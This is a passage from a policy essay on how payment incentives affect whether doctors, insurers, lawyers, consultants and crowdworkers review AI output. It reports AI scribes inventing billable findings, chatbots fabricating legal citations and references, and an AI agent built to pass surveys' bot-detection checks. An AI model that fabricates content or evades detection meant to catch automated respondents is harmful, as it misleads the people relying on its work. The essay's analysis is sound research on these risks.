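As of December 2026, no publicly reported False Claims Act case appears to depend on the use of an ambient AI scribe. That is little reassurance about how doctors use them, because whistleblower suits begin under seal and can take many years. One of the whistleblowers against Kaiser sued in 2013, the government filed its own complaint in 2021, and the case settled in January 2026. Most clinics adopted scribes in 2024 or later, so a case about their notes may already be under seal or may not be filed for years.

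Brady (2026) points out in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that scribe errors are also hard to detect. A clinic that deletes its recordings removes the best proof of those errors. The easiest case to bring would probably involve a clinic that knew its scribe was inventing billable findings, kept using it and paid its doctors by work RVU. Emails about the errors would show what the clinic knew, and a sample of recordings could show how many notes were wrong.

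Proskauer's *False Claims Act Roundup Series* (2026), published by the law firm, recommends regular audits that compare AI-generated billing codes with the clinical notes. Like a coder's chart review, such an audit would miss an examination that an AI scribe had invented, because the code would match the note.

ArentFox Schiff's *$37 Million FCA Settlement* reports that a Utah court dismissed a whistleblower's five-year-old suit against an anaesthesia company, at the government's request, after AI "hallucinations" turned up in a report by the whistleblower's expert. Like a doctor's note, the expert's report was supposed to carry weight because of the name on it.

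### Can whistleblowers keep suing?

Insiders are most likely to know that a doctor doesn't read her notes. A nurse may see her sign thirty drafts in two minutes, or a coder may notice the same heart examination in every chart. Neither would appear in claims data. Whistleblowers have strong incentives to come forward. Those in the Kaiser case shared $95 million, about 17% of the settlement. By April, whistleblowers had filed more than 780 new suits in fiscal year 2026, according to Gibson Dunn.

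Some whistleblowers are outsiders. Law360's *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* reports that whistleblowers increasingly use AI to search public data for possible cases, and that the surge in complaints also exposes more companies to false allegations. These searches should make it more likely that a practice is caught if its billing stands out from its neighbours', but they do little to catch a doctor who bills at ordinary levels and signs notes without reading them.

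Some judges think these suits are unconstitutional because they let private people who don't answer to the president enforce federal law. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida agreed and dismissed a suit by Clarissa Zafirov, a physician who accused her former employer and others of submitting false diagnoses to Medicare Advantage plans. The judge reasoned that a whistleblower acts as a federal officer, and that under the Constitution only the president, a court or a department head can appoint one.

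The Eleventh Circuit overturned that ruling on 1 September 2026 in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates*. It held that whistleblowers aren't officers because they don't hold a continuing position, according to Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026). The court did not decide two other arguments, about the president's executive power and duty to see that the laws are carried out. Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) notes that the Florida court must now consider them.

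Whistleblowers can therefore still sue everywhere in the country. However, challenges are pending in two other appeals courts, the Third and Fifth Circuits, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. The Third Circuit case is Janssen's appeal, in which the court has appointed a mediator. Three Supreme Court justices have expressed doubts about whistleblower suits, and Morrison Foerster expects the issue to reach that court. The Department of Justice has defended the suits.

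Georgetown Law, which tracks the Zafirov litigation, estimates that whistleblower suits deter fraud worth nearly ten times the amount they recover. That estimate is much less certain than the recoveries because nobody can observe deterred fraud directly. If the Supreme Court ended the suits, the government could still bring its own cases, as it did against Vohra. But it would have to find them without offering insiders a share of the money, and fraud involving unread notes is among the hardest to detect from outside.

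## The same pressure among insurers, lawyers, consultants and online workers

Lawyers, consultants, online workers and insurers' doctors are also paid for work that a person is supposed to have done, but none of them bills Medicare by visit level. If they too approve software's output without reading it, the cause can't be specific to doctors' billing, though it might still not be money. If people skip checks because of money, they should mostly let through profitable errors, such as an insurer's wrongful denials. If they are rushed or trust the software too much, they should also let through errors that cost them money, and people who earn nothing from the work should make the same mistakes.

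### Insurance doctors who sign denials in batches

When an insurer denies a claim, it saves money for itself or for the employer whose health plan it runs. In many American states a company doctor must review a claim before the insurer denies it on medical grounds. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect the doctor to examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and use medical judgment.

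In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, handled claims for some low-cost tests and treatments. Its system, PxDx, lists the diagnoses that justify each procedure and marks claims that don't match for denial. A company doctor then signs the denials in batches. According to internal records, doctors signed more than 300,000 of these denials in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims, which would take about 40 hours at that speed.

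Money explains this better than haste does. Alan Muney, the executive who developed the system, said that claims like these used to cost more to review than to pay. An ordinary denial passes through a nurse and a doctor, and former executives put the cost at up to a few hundred dollars. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. If a proper review cost $200, reviewing those denials would have cost about $3.6 million, so they would have saved money only if nobody examined them. Cigna had until then paid every claim for the test without opening the file, so the software made denials cheap enough to be worthwhile rather than replacing an existing review.

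Cigna also expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician, appealed after receiving a $350 bill for a blood test that confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

The company's doctors had less obvious reasons to go along, but its financial interest reached them through a time target. ProPublica's 2023 report mentions no bonus for denials, but it describes monthly scorecards of how many PxDx cases each doctor had cleared. A later article by the same two news organisations, reposted by PNHP, a physicians' campaign group, describes dashboards that allowed four minutes for a prior authorization, meaning an insurer's approval before treatment. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, recalled colleagues saying they couldn't do those cases well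 in four minutes.

Cigna (2023) called the coverage inaccurate and described PxDx as a simple way to pay doctors faster for a few relatively low-cost procedures. In a fuller reply, Cigna said that it automatically pays 94% of the claims in this process, that the denials are less than 1% of all its claims, and that the software only matches codes, without algorithms or AI. These figures are consistent with ProPublica's, since 300,000 denials would be the other 6% if the system handled about 5 million claims in those two months. The dispute is about what the doctor did before signing a denial, which Cigna's percentages don't measure.

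Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they say Cigna's doctors denied thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of the legal claims and, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, accepted that three of the patients could not sue over PxDx. But Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that he let others pursue claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, because Cigna's own requirements called for a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an algorithm but admitted using it to decide whether some services were medically necessary.

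No court has yet ruled on whether the reviews were adequate. By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The court had set the trial for November 2027. Plaintiffs in a similar Connecticut case are questioning the same Cigna witnesses, whose testimony may show how much the doctors looked at.

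PxDx is more than a decade old, so AI did not create this problem, but AI may spread it to decisions that a fixed list of codes couldn't handle. Raza, Gerke and Silcox (2026), in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, note growing reports of AI-assisted blanket denials, particularly in Medicare Advantage. Those plans receive a fixed payment per member, so they keep what they don't spend on care.

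### WISeR, where Medicare pays for denials

In January 2026 Medicare began paying technology companies to decide in advance whether it would cover certain treatments. The programme, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), applies to 41 kinds of service in six states, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The most common is an epidural steroid injection for back pain. The government encourages the companies to use AI, but a licensed clinician must review every denial.

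Medicare reimburses its regular contractors for the cost of their reviews but pays the WISeR companies a share of the spending they avert, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* sets out the terms. For each qualifying denial, the company earns a percentage of what the service usually costs in that region, and it earns nothing for an approval. It loses the payment if the doctor resubmits the request successfully or wins an appeal, and it must process any number of resubmissions at its own expense. CMS audits the decisions, lowers payments for inaccurate or late ones, and can end a company's participation.

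Suppose, for illustration, that a denial earns the company $100, a resubmission costs it $30 to process, and half of the doctors whose requests it wrongly denies resubmit and win. An average wrongful denial then brings in $50 and costs $15, for a gain of $35. Records that EFF, a digital-rights group, sued to obtain show that a low quality score cuts payment by only 5% to 10%. After a 10% cut, the gain is still $30. The cut also applies to justified denials, so a company with 1,000 of those would lose $10,000 and need more than 330 wrongful denials to make it up. The penalty could therefore deter a few careless denials, but a company that denied requests carelessly on a large scale could still profit unless CMS ended its contract.

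EFF found that two of the companies turned down more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix Health, which handles Washington State, denied more than it approved. In March CMS wrote to Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions", according to Hanson. But a high denial rate could also mean that many requests were weak, since CMS chose services it suspected of being wasteful.

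Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that in Texas about 62% of requests were approved at first, and 84% were approved after a physician reviewed the rest. The physician's review therefore reversed 22 of every 38 initial refusals, or 58%. Doctors who rubber-stamped the software would not have reversed so many. But if a clinician had already reviewed those refusals, as CMS requires, either that first check was poor or the requests lacked documents that doctors supplied later, and the figures don't show which.

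Some failures went against the companies' financial interest. Innovaccer, which handles Ohio, told CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until it was ready. Those approvals would earn it nothing. The programme started six months after its announcement, and a rushed start explains this plan much better than payment does. Hanson describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies in the first three months, mostly about backlogs and missing decision letters. New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases waiting for a letter, some for up to 23 days, and a company that earns money from denials gains little by failing to send them.

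Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first study of WISeR's effects in *JAMA* in October 2026. They compared traditional Medicare patients' use of the targeted services in the six pilot states and elsewhere, from two years before the launch to six months after it. Relative to the other states, steroid injections fell by 15% and the remaining services by about 20%, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. Services that CMS had planned to include but then left out showed no significant change, so the approval requirement probably caused the fall. Much of the gap came from growth elsewhere, as injections fell by 7% in the pilot states and rose by 14% in the others, according to Levin-Scherz's *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (2026).

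The effect on injections shrank from 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second. Doctors may have learned what a request needs to contain, or the companies may have fixed their early problems. Neprash says the study can't show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, and a fall in use doesn't show whether clinicians read each request or only clicked. Better evidence would be the share of denials that doctors overturned and how long the clinicians spent on each. In June, Rep. DelBene's office (2026) wrote to CMS asking for the appeal rate in each state.

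### Lawyers

Many lawyers bill companies by the hour, while those who represent injured people usually take a share of the award. Either way, a lawyer who signs a document for an American federal court certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. AI tools can now draft such a document in minutes, but they sometimes include fake citations that look real.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, explains how lawyers should bill for work done with AI. A lawyer who bills by the hour must bill for the time she actually spent. If she takes 15 minutes to give the software the facts for a court document, she may charge for those 15 minutes and for the time she spends checking the draft, but not for the hours the software saved her. A flat fee may also become unreasonable if the work now takes far less time. The opinion is advisory, since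 state authorities discipline lawyers, but under it the client pays for review, as in the earlier example of the consultant who charged $300 an hour.

Judges have ruled on AI and legal fees in a few cases. In 2018 an Ontario judge reduced the legal costs awarded to a winning party, partly because AI would have shortened the research. In 2024 a federal judge in New York gave no weight to a ChatGPT estimate of a reasonable hourly rate, which a law firm had offered to support its bill. Neither case involved a lawyer who charged for hours that software had saved.

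Unchecked citations are much better documented. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawyer used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim, and it invented several court decisions. He wasn't admitted to that federal court, so a colleague signed the filing without reading any of the cases. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The colleague acted much like doctors who sign drafts unread, but he was relying on another lawyer and didn't know that ChatGPT had done the research.

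In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in September 2025. He had written his own brief, asked ChatGPT to improve it and filed it without reading the result, and 21 of its 23 case quotations were invented. The court refused to make him pay the other side's legal fees because the other side's lawyers hadn't noticed the false citations until the court raised them.

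Payment doesn't explain these failures well. A lawyer who bills by the hour earns more by looking up each citation. A lawyer working for a share of the award gains nothing from a citation that any opponent can expose in minutes. The first lawyer in *Mata* said he hadn't known that ChatGPT could make up cases. People who represent themselves in court have also filed many documents with invented citations, although nobody pays them to write. Pay may still matter to a lawyer working for a flat fee or a share of the award, who keeps whatever time she saves.

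These cases can't show how often lawyers overbill. An opponent or a judge can check a citation, but only the lawyer knows how long she worked. A client billed for six hours of drafting has little to compare the bill with, so the false hours that economic theory predicts would rarely come to court.

### Deloitte's refund in Australia

Consultants often work for a fixed price. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about 440,000 Australian dollars to review an automated system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in 2025, Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited publications that didn't exist and attributed a quotation to a court judgment that didn't contain it.

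Deloitte corrected the report and agreed to give up the last instalment of its fee. In the new version, it disclosed that the team had used OpenAI's GPT-4o language model for part of the work. The department said the findings and recommendations had not changed. Later in 2025, journalists in Canada found false citations in a health workforce plan that Deloitte had written for Newfoundland and Labrador. The firm again stood by its recommendations.

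A fixed price rewards a firm for spending fewer hours, so Deloitte had a financial reason to skip checking the references. But checking a reference list takes a junior employee perhaps a day, and the saving is trivial compared with the fee and the embarrassment. Nothing published shows that anyone at Deloitte made this calculation. Careless trust in the software explains the case at least as well.

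It also shows a weakness in fixed fees, which Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos recommend over hourly billing for consulting. Under an hourly contract, the client could at least have paid for the checking. Under a fixed fee, the client depends on someone finding the errors and on the contract allowing it to withhold payment. Here an outsider, Rudge, found the errors after publication. He told the Associated Press that the first one he noticed was a nonexistent book attributed to a law professor at his own university.

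### Online workers

Researchers and companies hire people on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise texts, label data and answer surveys. They usually pay a fixed sum for each accepted task. They want human work, often to study how people think or to train software on it.

In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West, at the Swiss university EPFL, asked 44 workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise abstracts from medical research papers. They recorded keystrokes to detect pasted text, and trained a classifier to recognise summaries that ChatGPT had written. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The sample was small, and language models are especially good at summarising, so the figure doesn't apply to all online work.

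Newer estimates are close to the lower end of that range. The same group, with other colleagues, later found a rate of about 30% in a summarising task on another platform, Prolific, when the instructions didn't mention AI. Asking workers not to use it and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero found that 34% of the online participants they surveyed admitted using a language model to help answer open-ended questions. Some people probably don't admit it, so the real share may be higher.

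Payment is a natural explanation here. A worker paid $1 for a summary earns $4 an hour if it takes her 15 minutes by hand, and $30 an hour if it takes 2 minutes with a chatbot. She has no licence to lose, she will never meet the buyer, and the buyer usually can't tell whether she used a chatbot. The Prolific results fit this explanation, since making a chatbot harder to use reduces the gain. But a request not to use one may also have stopped people who hadn't known that buyers objected, and the researchers didn't vary the pay. A worker on an hourly wage might also use a chatbot because it is easier.

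These results also bear on the laboratory evidence about checking. Jain and colleagues compared online workers who judged sentences unaided with others who had an AI fact-checker. If some of the first group privately consulted a chatbot, the study was partly comparing two kinds of AI help. Researchers may find it harder to rule this out as software improves. In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth, built an AI agent that answered surveys and passed 99.8% of the standard questions meant to catch inattentive or automated respondents.

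### Where money explains the lapse

Cigna provides the clearest evidence that financial incentives can eliminate a review, because its own estimates show that the denials were worth making only without one. But the company made that decision, and its doctors seem to have responded to volume targets rather than payment per signature. Online workers are the clearest case of individuals whose own pay rewards passing off AI output as human work. The size of that effect will remain unknown until someone varies the pay.

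WISeR gives companies a direct financial reason to approve a machine's denials without much thought, but its first-year results don't show that they did. The delays and the planned automatic approvals came from haste. The Texas reversals could mean either that the second check worked or that the first one failed, and only the case records could show which. Deloitte's false references and the lawyers' invented citations mostly show misplaced trust in software, though fixed fees may have made checking less attractive.

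Like the online worker, a doctor with a bonus for work RVUs earns the same for an unread draft as for one she has read carefully, and like Cigna's doctors, she may have an employer who sets the pace. She also has reasons to read that they lack, since she has met the patient, may see him again and can lose her licence. Lawyers have similar reasons, and some still filed briefs they hadn't read, so changing how doctors are paid would probably not stop all of them from signing unread notes.

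## Payment rules that reduce the reward for unread notes

A doctor who signs a note without reading it saves time, which she can fill with another paid visit, and she sometimes collects a higher fee because she left in a sentence that supports one. In the earlier calculation, her time was worth $3 a minute, so two minutes of reading was worthwhile only if more than 3% of drafts contained a serious error. Payment rules can change that result by reducing what the extra visit or sentence earns. Medicare and private insurers already use several such rules, and employers can write others into their contracts.

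### Visit levels without counted items

The 2021 change stopped reviewers from counting history and examination items, which removed most of the billing value of one kind of scribe error. A false statement that the heart sounded normal, for example, no longer adds to the count.

Other statements in a draft can now raise the billing level, such as that an old test result was reviewed or that a treatment was considered and rejected. These are harder to check than an examination, because a patient can say whether anyone listened to her heart but not whether the doctor thought about her kidney results. Doctors billed more visits at level 4 in the years around the change, but those figures don't measure whether notes became more accurate or whether doctors read them more carefully.

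In 2018, CMS proposed going much further by paying a single rate for office visits from level 2 to level 5, which would have removed any reward for moving a visit between those levels. The single rate never took effect. It would have paid a doctor the same for a ten-minute sore throat visit as for forty minutes with a patient who has heart failure and diabetes. Doctors would have had a reason to prefer simple visits and to ask complicated patients to come back for a second one.

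The 2027 fee schedule will slightly increase the reward for billing a visit at a higher level. Medicare pays a supplement for the extra complexity of some office visits, which until now has been a flat amount. *Medicare's final 2027 fee schedule cuts pay* (Littrell, 2026) reports that from January the supplement will be 16% of the visit's fee. Clinicians in certain accountable care organisations, groups that share in the savings if their patients cost Medicare less than expected, can claim 32% instead. CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026) presents the 16% as an equal percentage increase for every level, but it is worth more dollars at a higher level. At the 2027 rate, moving a visit from level 3 to level 4 adds about $20 to the work part of the fee. With the supplement it will add about $23, or $27 in the accountable care groups.

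### Taking back the saved time

Medicare's efficiency adjustment is based on the assumption that clinicians get faster with experience and better technology, so fees set years ago now pay for more work than the service takes. According to McDermott+'s *A Halloween “treat”*, CMS cut the work RVUs of the affected services by 2.5%, along with the time it assumes clinicians spend performing them. CMS got the 2.5% by adding up five years of productivity adjustments from the Medicare Economic Index, which tracks the cost of running a practice, rather than by timing clinicians. CMS will recalculate the adjustment every three years, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Dive Into the 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (2025), so the next cut should come in 2029.

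The cut is small for any one service. A procedure worth 2.00 work RVUs falls to 1.95, which takes $1.67 off the fee in 2026. But the cut applies to most services. AuntMinnie's *Medicare updates 2026* cites an AMA count of only 393 exempt services, based on the proposed rule. Office visits are exempt because doctors can bill them by time.

CMS also had a policy reason for exempting such services. Open Minds' *Final Medicare Physician Fee Schedule For 2026 Includes Policies To Address Undervaluation* quotes the agency's view that Medicare has long overpaid for certain procedures and underpaid for time-intensive services such as primary care. AI scribes weaken this reason for exempting visits because writing the note is the part of a visit they shorten, though the agency's view may well be right.

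If CMS dropped the exemption, the 2.5% cut would take back most of the average saving from a scribe, which in the five-centre study was 16 minutes per eight hours of scheduled patients, or about 3%. But it would do almost nothing to encourage review. If the value of the doctor's time also fell by 2.5%, two minutes of reading would cost her $5.85 instead of $6, and reading would be worthwhile once 2.9% of drafts contained a serious error instead of 3%. Lowering that threshold to 1% would require cutting the value of her time by two thirds. The cut would also apply equally to doctors who spend the saved minutes checking drafts, those who spend them on extra visits and those who have no scribe. Some doctors would probably add visits to make up the lost income.

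*Physicians criticize CMS' efficiency adjustment*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 34 medical organisations opposed even the limited version. In a letter to congressional leaders, they called it "flawed" and predicted severe consequences for doctors' pay. Susan Huang, chief physician executive of the Providence hospital system, said that affected physicians would get essentially no increase from Medicare in 2026. That is about right for the work part of the fee, because the conversion factor for most clinicians rose by 3.26% that year, according to National Law Review, and a 2.5% cut in work RVUs leaves a rise of about 0.7%.

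The cut can also reduce employed doctors' pay through bonuses based on work RVUs. VMG Health's *How the 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Could Affect Physician Compensation Models* (2026) lists the adjustment as one of three notable changes that could affect doctors' pay. A surgeon paid $50 per work RVU would lose $2.50 on the procedure in the example unless her employer kept using the old values.

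In its July 2026 proposal for 2027, CMS kept the adjustment for services that doctors don't bill by time. SIR, a society of interventional radiologists, notes that CMS also proposed applying it to new and revised services whose recommended values didn't already reflect expected efficiency gains. Office visits would remain exempt.

CMS has a different reason for the 20% reduction for same-day visits and minor procedures in 2027. It believes it pays twice for some of the same work. It first proposed halving the fee for the cheaper service and including major operations. After doctors objected, it softened the rule and exempted doctors of different specialties in the same group. Littrell reports that CMS expects the largest effects in dermatology, podiatry and ear, nose and throat surgery. A practice can avoid the reduction by booking the procedure for another day, but the patient then has to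 make a second trip.

### Salary and capitation

A salaried doctor earns nothing extra for another visit, so a saved minute is worth only what she can do with it, such as answering messages or going home. If she values that at $1 a minute, the two minutes she spends reading a draft cost her $2, and reading is worthwhile when more than 1% of drafts contain a serious error. Paying her a salary could therefore change her decision much more than a small fee cut would. But three quarters of the doctors in Doximity's survey wanted to use the time AI saved for their personal lives, and a doctor who is late to collect her children may value a minute at well over $1 even on a salary.

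Capitation changes the practice's incentives in a similar way. If a practice receives $30 per patient per month, it earns nothing extra by adding a visit or billing a visit at a higher level. A wrong note can also cost it money. If an invented symptom leads to an unnecessary scan, an organisation that pays for its patients' care out of a fixed budget bears the cost, while a fee-for-service hospital collects a fee. Dai and colleagues add that fuller records could lead to earlier treatment and lower costs in the long run, and a capitated organisation would keep some of those savings.

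The practice in this example can still earn more from saved time by accepting more patients, each of whom brings in $360 a year. It can also do less for the patients it has. For example, Medicare's fixed fees for surgery also cover follow-up visits in the days or weeks after an operation. CMS says it has several years of data showing that these visits "are not occurring", although it still pays for them. A fixed payment for a patient's care would likewise cover note review without showing whether it took place.

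Risk adjustment still rewards recording more diagnoses. Suppose a false diagnosis brings a Medicare Advantage plan $2,000 a year and the plan's contract passes half of it to the practice. To earn the same $1,000 from visits, the practice would have to raise nearly 50 of them from level 3 to level 4. A doctor paid this way has less reason to rush through her notes, but her practice has more reason to want her to leave an extra diagnosis in.

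Salary alone doesn't remove the pressure. Kaiser Permanente's doctors are largely salaried, but the government alleged that the company set them diagnosis goals and tied bonuses to those goals.

Medicare may use fixed payments more widely. In the 2027 proposal, CMS asked for comments on paying for primary care in advance, within accountable care organisations and possibly across traditional Medicare. KFF reports that policymakers are increasingly interested in changing how traditional Medicare pays doctors. CMS already relies on accountable care organisations to restrain spending. In 2024, 75% of the 476 organisations earned shared savings totalling $4.1 billion, and CMS estimates that Medicare saved a net $2.5 billion against its projections.

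Those savings are weak evidence of how carefully anyone reviews notes. Clinicians in these groups generally still bill for each visit, and the 32% supplement will make billing a higher level worth more to them than to other doctors. CMS partly offsets this incentive by counting claims with the supplement towards the group's spending. But the doctor gets credit for the whole visit, while the group shares the effect on its savings. A direct test would compare salaried doctors with doctors on work-RVU bonuses, all using the same scribe, but no such comparison appears to exist.

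### A separate price for the software's work

Another approach is to pay for AI work as AI work, so that nobody has to pretend a person did it. American billing rules already allow this for one eye test, which screens people with diabetes for retinal damage. In a family doctor's office, an assistant photographs the patient's eyes, and software decides whether the images show disease that needs a specialist. Since 2021 a billing code has covered this test when the software makes the decision on its own. The code has no work RVUs, because no clinician interprets the images. Separate codes cover photographs that a person reads.

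An open price of this kind would have removed much of the reason for R. P. Reddy's scheme, in which hospitals paid for a radiologist's opinion and got an assistant's. If software can read a scan well enough alone, a hospital can buy that reading at the price for software; otherwise, the hospital knows that it still needs a radiologist.

Separate prices work less well when software and a person share the work. *How should health care pay for clinical AI?* (Shryock, 2026) describes a Peterson Health Technology Institute report that uses high blood pressure treatment as its example. The institute argues that payment would need to vary with how much clinical judgment the software takes on. Suppose one program suggests a new dose for a doctor to approve, and another adjusts doses itself within set limits. If an insurer paid $20 for the independent program and $50 for the doctor's decision with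 the program's help, a doctor could earn the extra $30 by clicking "approve". A separate price for software means no one has to falsely claim human work to be paid, but there is still a reward for doing so whenever the human version pays more.

The Peterson report also warns that paying for clinical AI through fee-for-service could reward extra billable activity and raise costs. A fee for every software reading gives clinics a reason to order more readings, including ones that patients don't need. Pay-for-performance and capitation may instead give too little reward for adopting AI that improves patients' health.

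Medicare does not pay separately for AI scribes. Dai and colleagues argue that practices therefore depend on accurate coding to pay for the software, since higher bills are the main way to recover its cost. An AMA advisory group is working on how to code and pay for AI, including scribes. One question is whether Medicare should count the software as a cost of running a practice, which would raise the RVUs for practice costs.

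Medicare could pay for AI scribes directly for less than a dollar a visit. A scribe that costs $150 to $200 a month and drafts 250 notes in that time costs 60 to 80 cents a note. With that payment, a practice would no longer need to bill visits at higher levels to afford the software. But it would still collect about $20 more whenever a draft raised a visit from level 3 to level 4, so the temptation to bill higher would remain. A fee for each AI-drafted note would also reward doctors for using the scribe in visits where they would write a better note by hand.

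CMS has moved towards separate payment elsewhere. McDermott+'s *CY 2027 Physician Fee Schedule (PFS) proposed rule takeaways* describes a July 2026 proposal to pay under the physician fee schedule for laboratory services that consist only of an algorithm, as "software as a medical service". CMS also asked in the proposal how payment for primary care should account for technology.

The final rule for 2027 applies the same idea to human work. Medicare will have separate codes for the time clinical staff spend on conversations in which patients plan for future medical decisions. The existing codes will cover only minutes the doctor or other billing practitioner personally spends. A practice will no longer need to present a nurse's half hour as the doctor's, although Medicare must still trust the practice to record the minutes honestly. CMS could divide a visit fee in the same way, paying one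 amount for drafting the note and another for reviewing it. The amount for review would depend on some evidence that the review happened.

### Automatic downcoding

Private insurers have responded to higher bills by paying less than doctors ask for. On 1 October 2025, Cigna began automatically lowering many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher level, according to Dai and colleagues. Aetna Better Health has applied similar reviews.

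Insurers see AI as a growing cost. DHI's *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026) describes a survey by the consulting firm PwC of actuaries at 27 health plans, which cover more than 103 million people through employers. The actuaries expect employer plans' cost of treating the same patient to rise by 9% in 2027. Nearly 70% of them put AI documentation and coding tools among the top three causes, and about one in five put them first. But PwC ranks causes by how far they depart from past trends, and it attributes more of the 9% to labour, supplies and greater use of care than to AI tools. The actuaries also work for the insurers that pay these costs, which may bias their answers.

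Insurers usually can't tell which claims are inflated, because claims arrive without the notes. If they could, downcoding would remove the reward for an inflated draft. Suppose doctors send an insurer 100 level 4 claims, 80 of them correct and 20 inflated, and each level is worth $20. By lowering all 100 by one level, the insurer avoids $400 it didn't owe and withholds $1,600 it did. Real policies are more selective, but whether they work as a check on inflated claims or as a fee cut depends on what proportion of the claims they lower were correct.

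Doctors object that they lose payment for care they gave and then have to do more paperwork to recover it. If finding and sending the note takes an assistant 20 minutes at $30 an hour and the doctor 5 minutes at $3 a minute, the appeal costs $25 and recovers $20. A small practice would sensibly give up, even if it were certain to win. Large hospital systems can spread the cost over many claims, and they have staff who check that documentation supports the codes. Fierce Healthcare's *AI speeds up prior auth, coding while driving higher costs* reports a similar worry from the Peterson institute's January 2026 workshop. According to the institute's report on the workshop, "across-the-board downcoding" has unknown effects and may do the most harm to providers that haven't yet adopted AI.

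This burden gives practices a reason to buy an AI scribe. A doctor who writes two accurate lines after a difficult visit has little to support a level 4 claim, while an AI draft that spells out every result and option will probably pass the insurer's check, whether or not the doctor read it. Downcoding based on documentation therefore favours long, well-organised notes over carefully reviewed ones.

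Downcoding may also encourage upcoding. A doctor who expects Cigna to lower her claim by one level can bill a level 4 visit as level 5 and receive the level 4 fee. She would get the right payment by making a false claim, and colleagues who billed honestly would receive less. Dai and colleagues want regulators to make insurers publish their downcoding criteria and let doctors appeal. Published criteria would help doctors who bill honestly, but vendors would also learn exactly what a draft needs to contain.

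### Schedules, bonuses and vendor contracts

An employed doctor's schedule affects her review of notes more directly than Medicare's fees do. Bala (2026), in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, warns about productivity targets that count the saved minutes twice, as time for review and as time for more patients. Bala writes for a medical billing company, so the warning is a practitioner's judgment, not a research finding, but figures from the five-centre study support it. Clinicians who used a scribe in at least half their visits saved 27.3 minutes per eight hours of scheduled patients. One added 20-minute visit would leave them about 7 minutes, some of which they would need for that visit's note, and a 30-minute visit would take more time than they had saved.

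A clinician who falls behind can catch up by checking less. Her employer collects the revenue from the extra visit, while she is responsible for any error she misses. Bala quotes Australia's Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, whose 2025 guidance leaves responsibility for the accuracy of AI-drafted records with the clinician.

Employers could also pay for review directly by counting it towards bonuses. Two minutes of a doctor's time at $3 a minute is $6 a note, or 0.12 work RVUs in a contract that pays $50 per RVU. Over 3,000 notes a year, the credit would cost $18,000 per doctor, about six times the yearly revenue gain that Holmgren and colleagues estimated at UCSF, so the scribe's added revenue couldn't fund it. A credit for declaring a review would also encourage false declarations, as the photograph experiment suggests, so the employer would need to check them.

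Leaving the schedule alone is much cheaper. Rotenstein and colleagues estimate that an employer that didn't book the extra visits would give up about $2,000 a year per clinician. Doctors might not spend the free minutes reading notes, but they would have one less reason to skip it. An employer that pays by work RVU would probably also have to change the bonus, because clinicians in that study added visits even though no centre required them to.

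Vendor contracts can add to the pressure for higher billing codes. A vendor that took 20% of the revenue its scribe adds would earn about $4 each time a draft moved a visit from level 3 to level 4, and would lose money if it taught the software to leave out a doubtful result. Under a flat subscription, the vendor earns the same either way, but some pressure remains because clients who want higher revenue may still switch to a vendor that promises it. Doximity now gives doctors a basic scribe for free, and Dai and colleagues think vendors will increasingly compete on what their software does with the transcript, including how well the note supports higher codes. In a July 2025 funding announcement, the vendor Ambience Healthcare promoted its product as one that "drives revenue-cycle performance", meaning billing and collection.

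Dai and colleagues advise health systems to compare the price of a scribe with that of low-cost alternatives, to see what they are paying for beyond transcription. They also recommend clawbacks, under which the vendor returns part of its fee if insurers respond by cutting payments. A clawback would give the vendor a financial stake in whether insurers accept the higher codes on review. But a false note can pass review, so the clause would protect the health system's budget more than the accuracy of its records.

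### The proposals of Dai, Kvedar and Polsky

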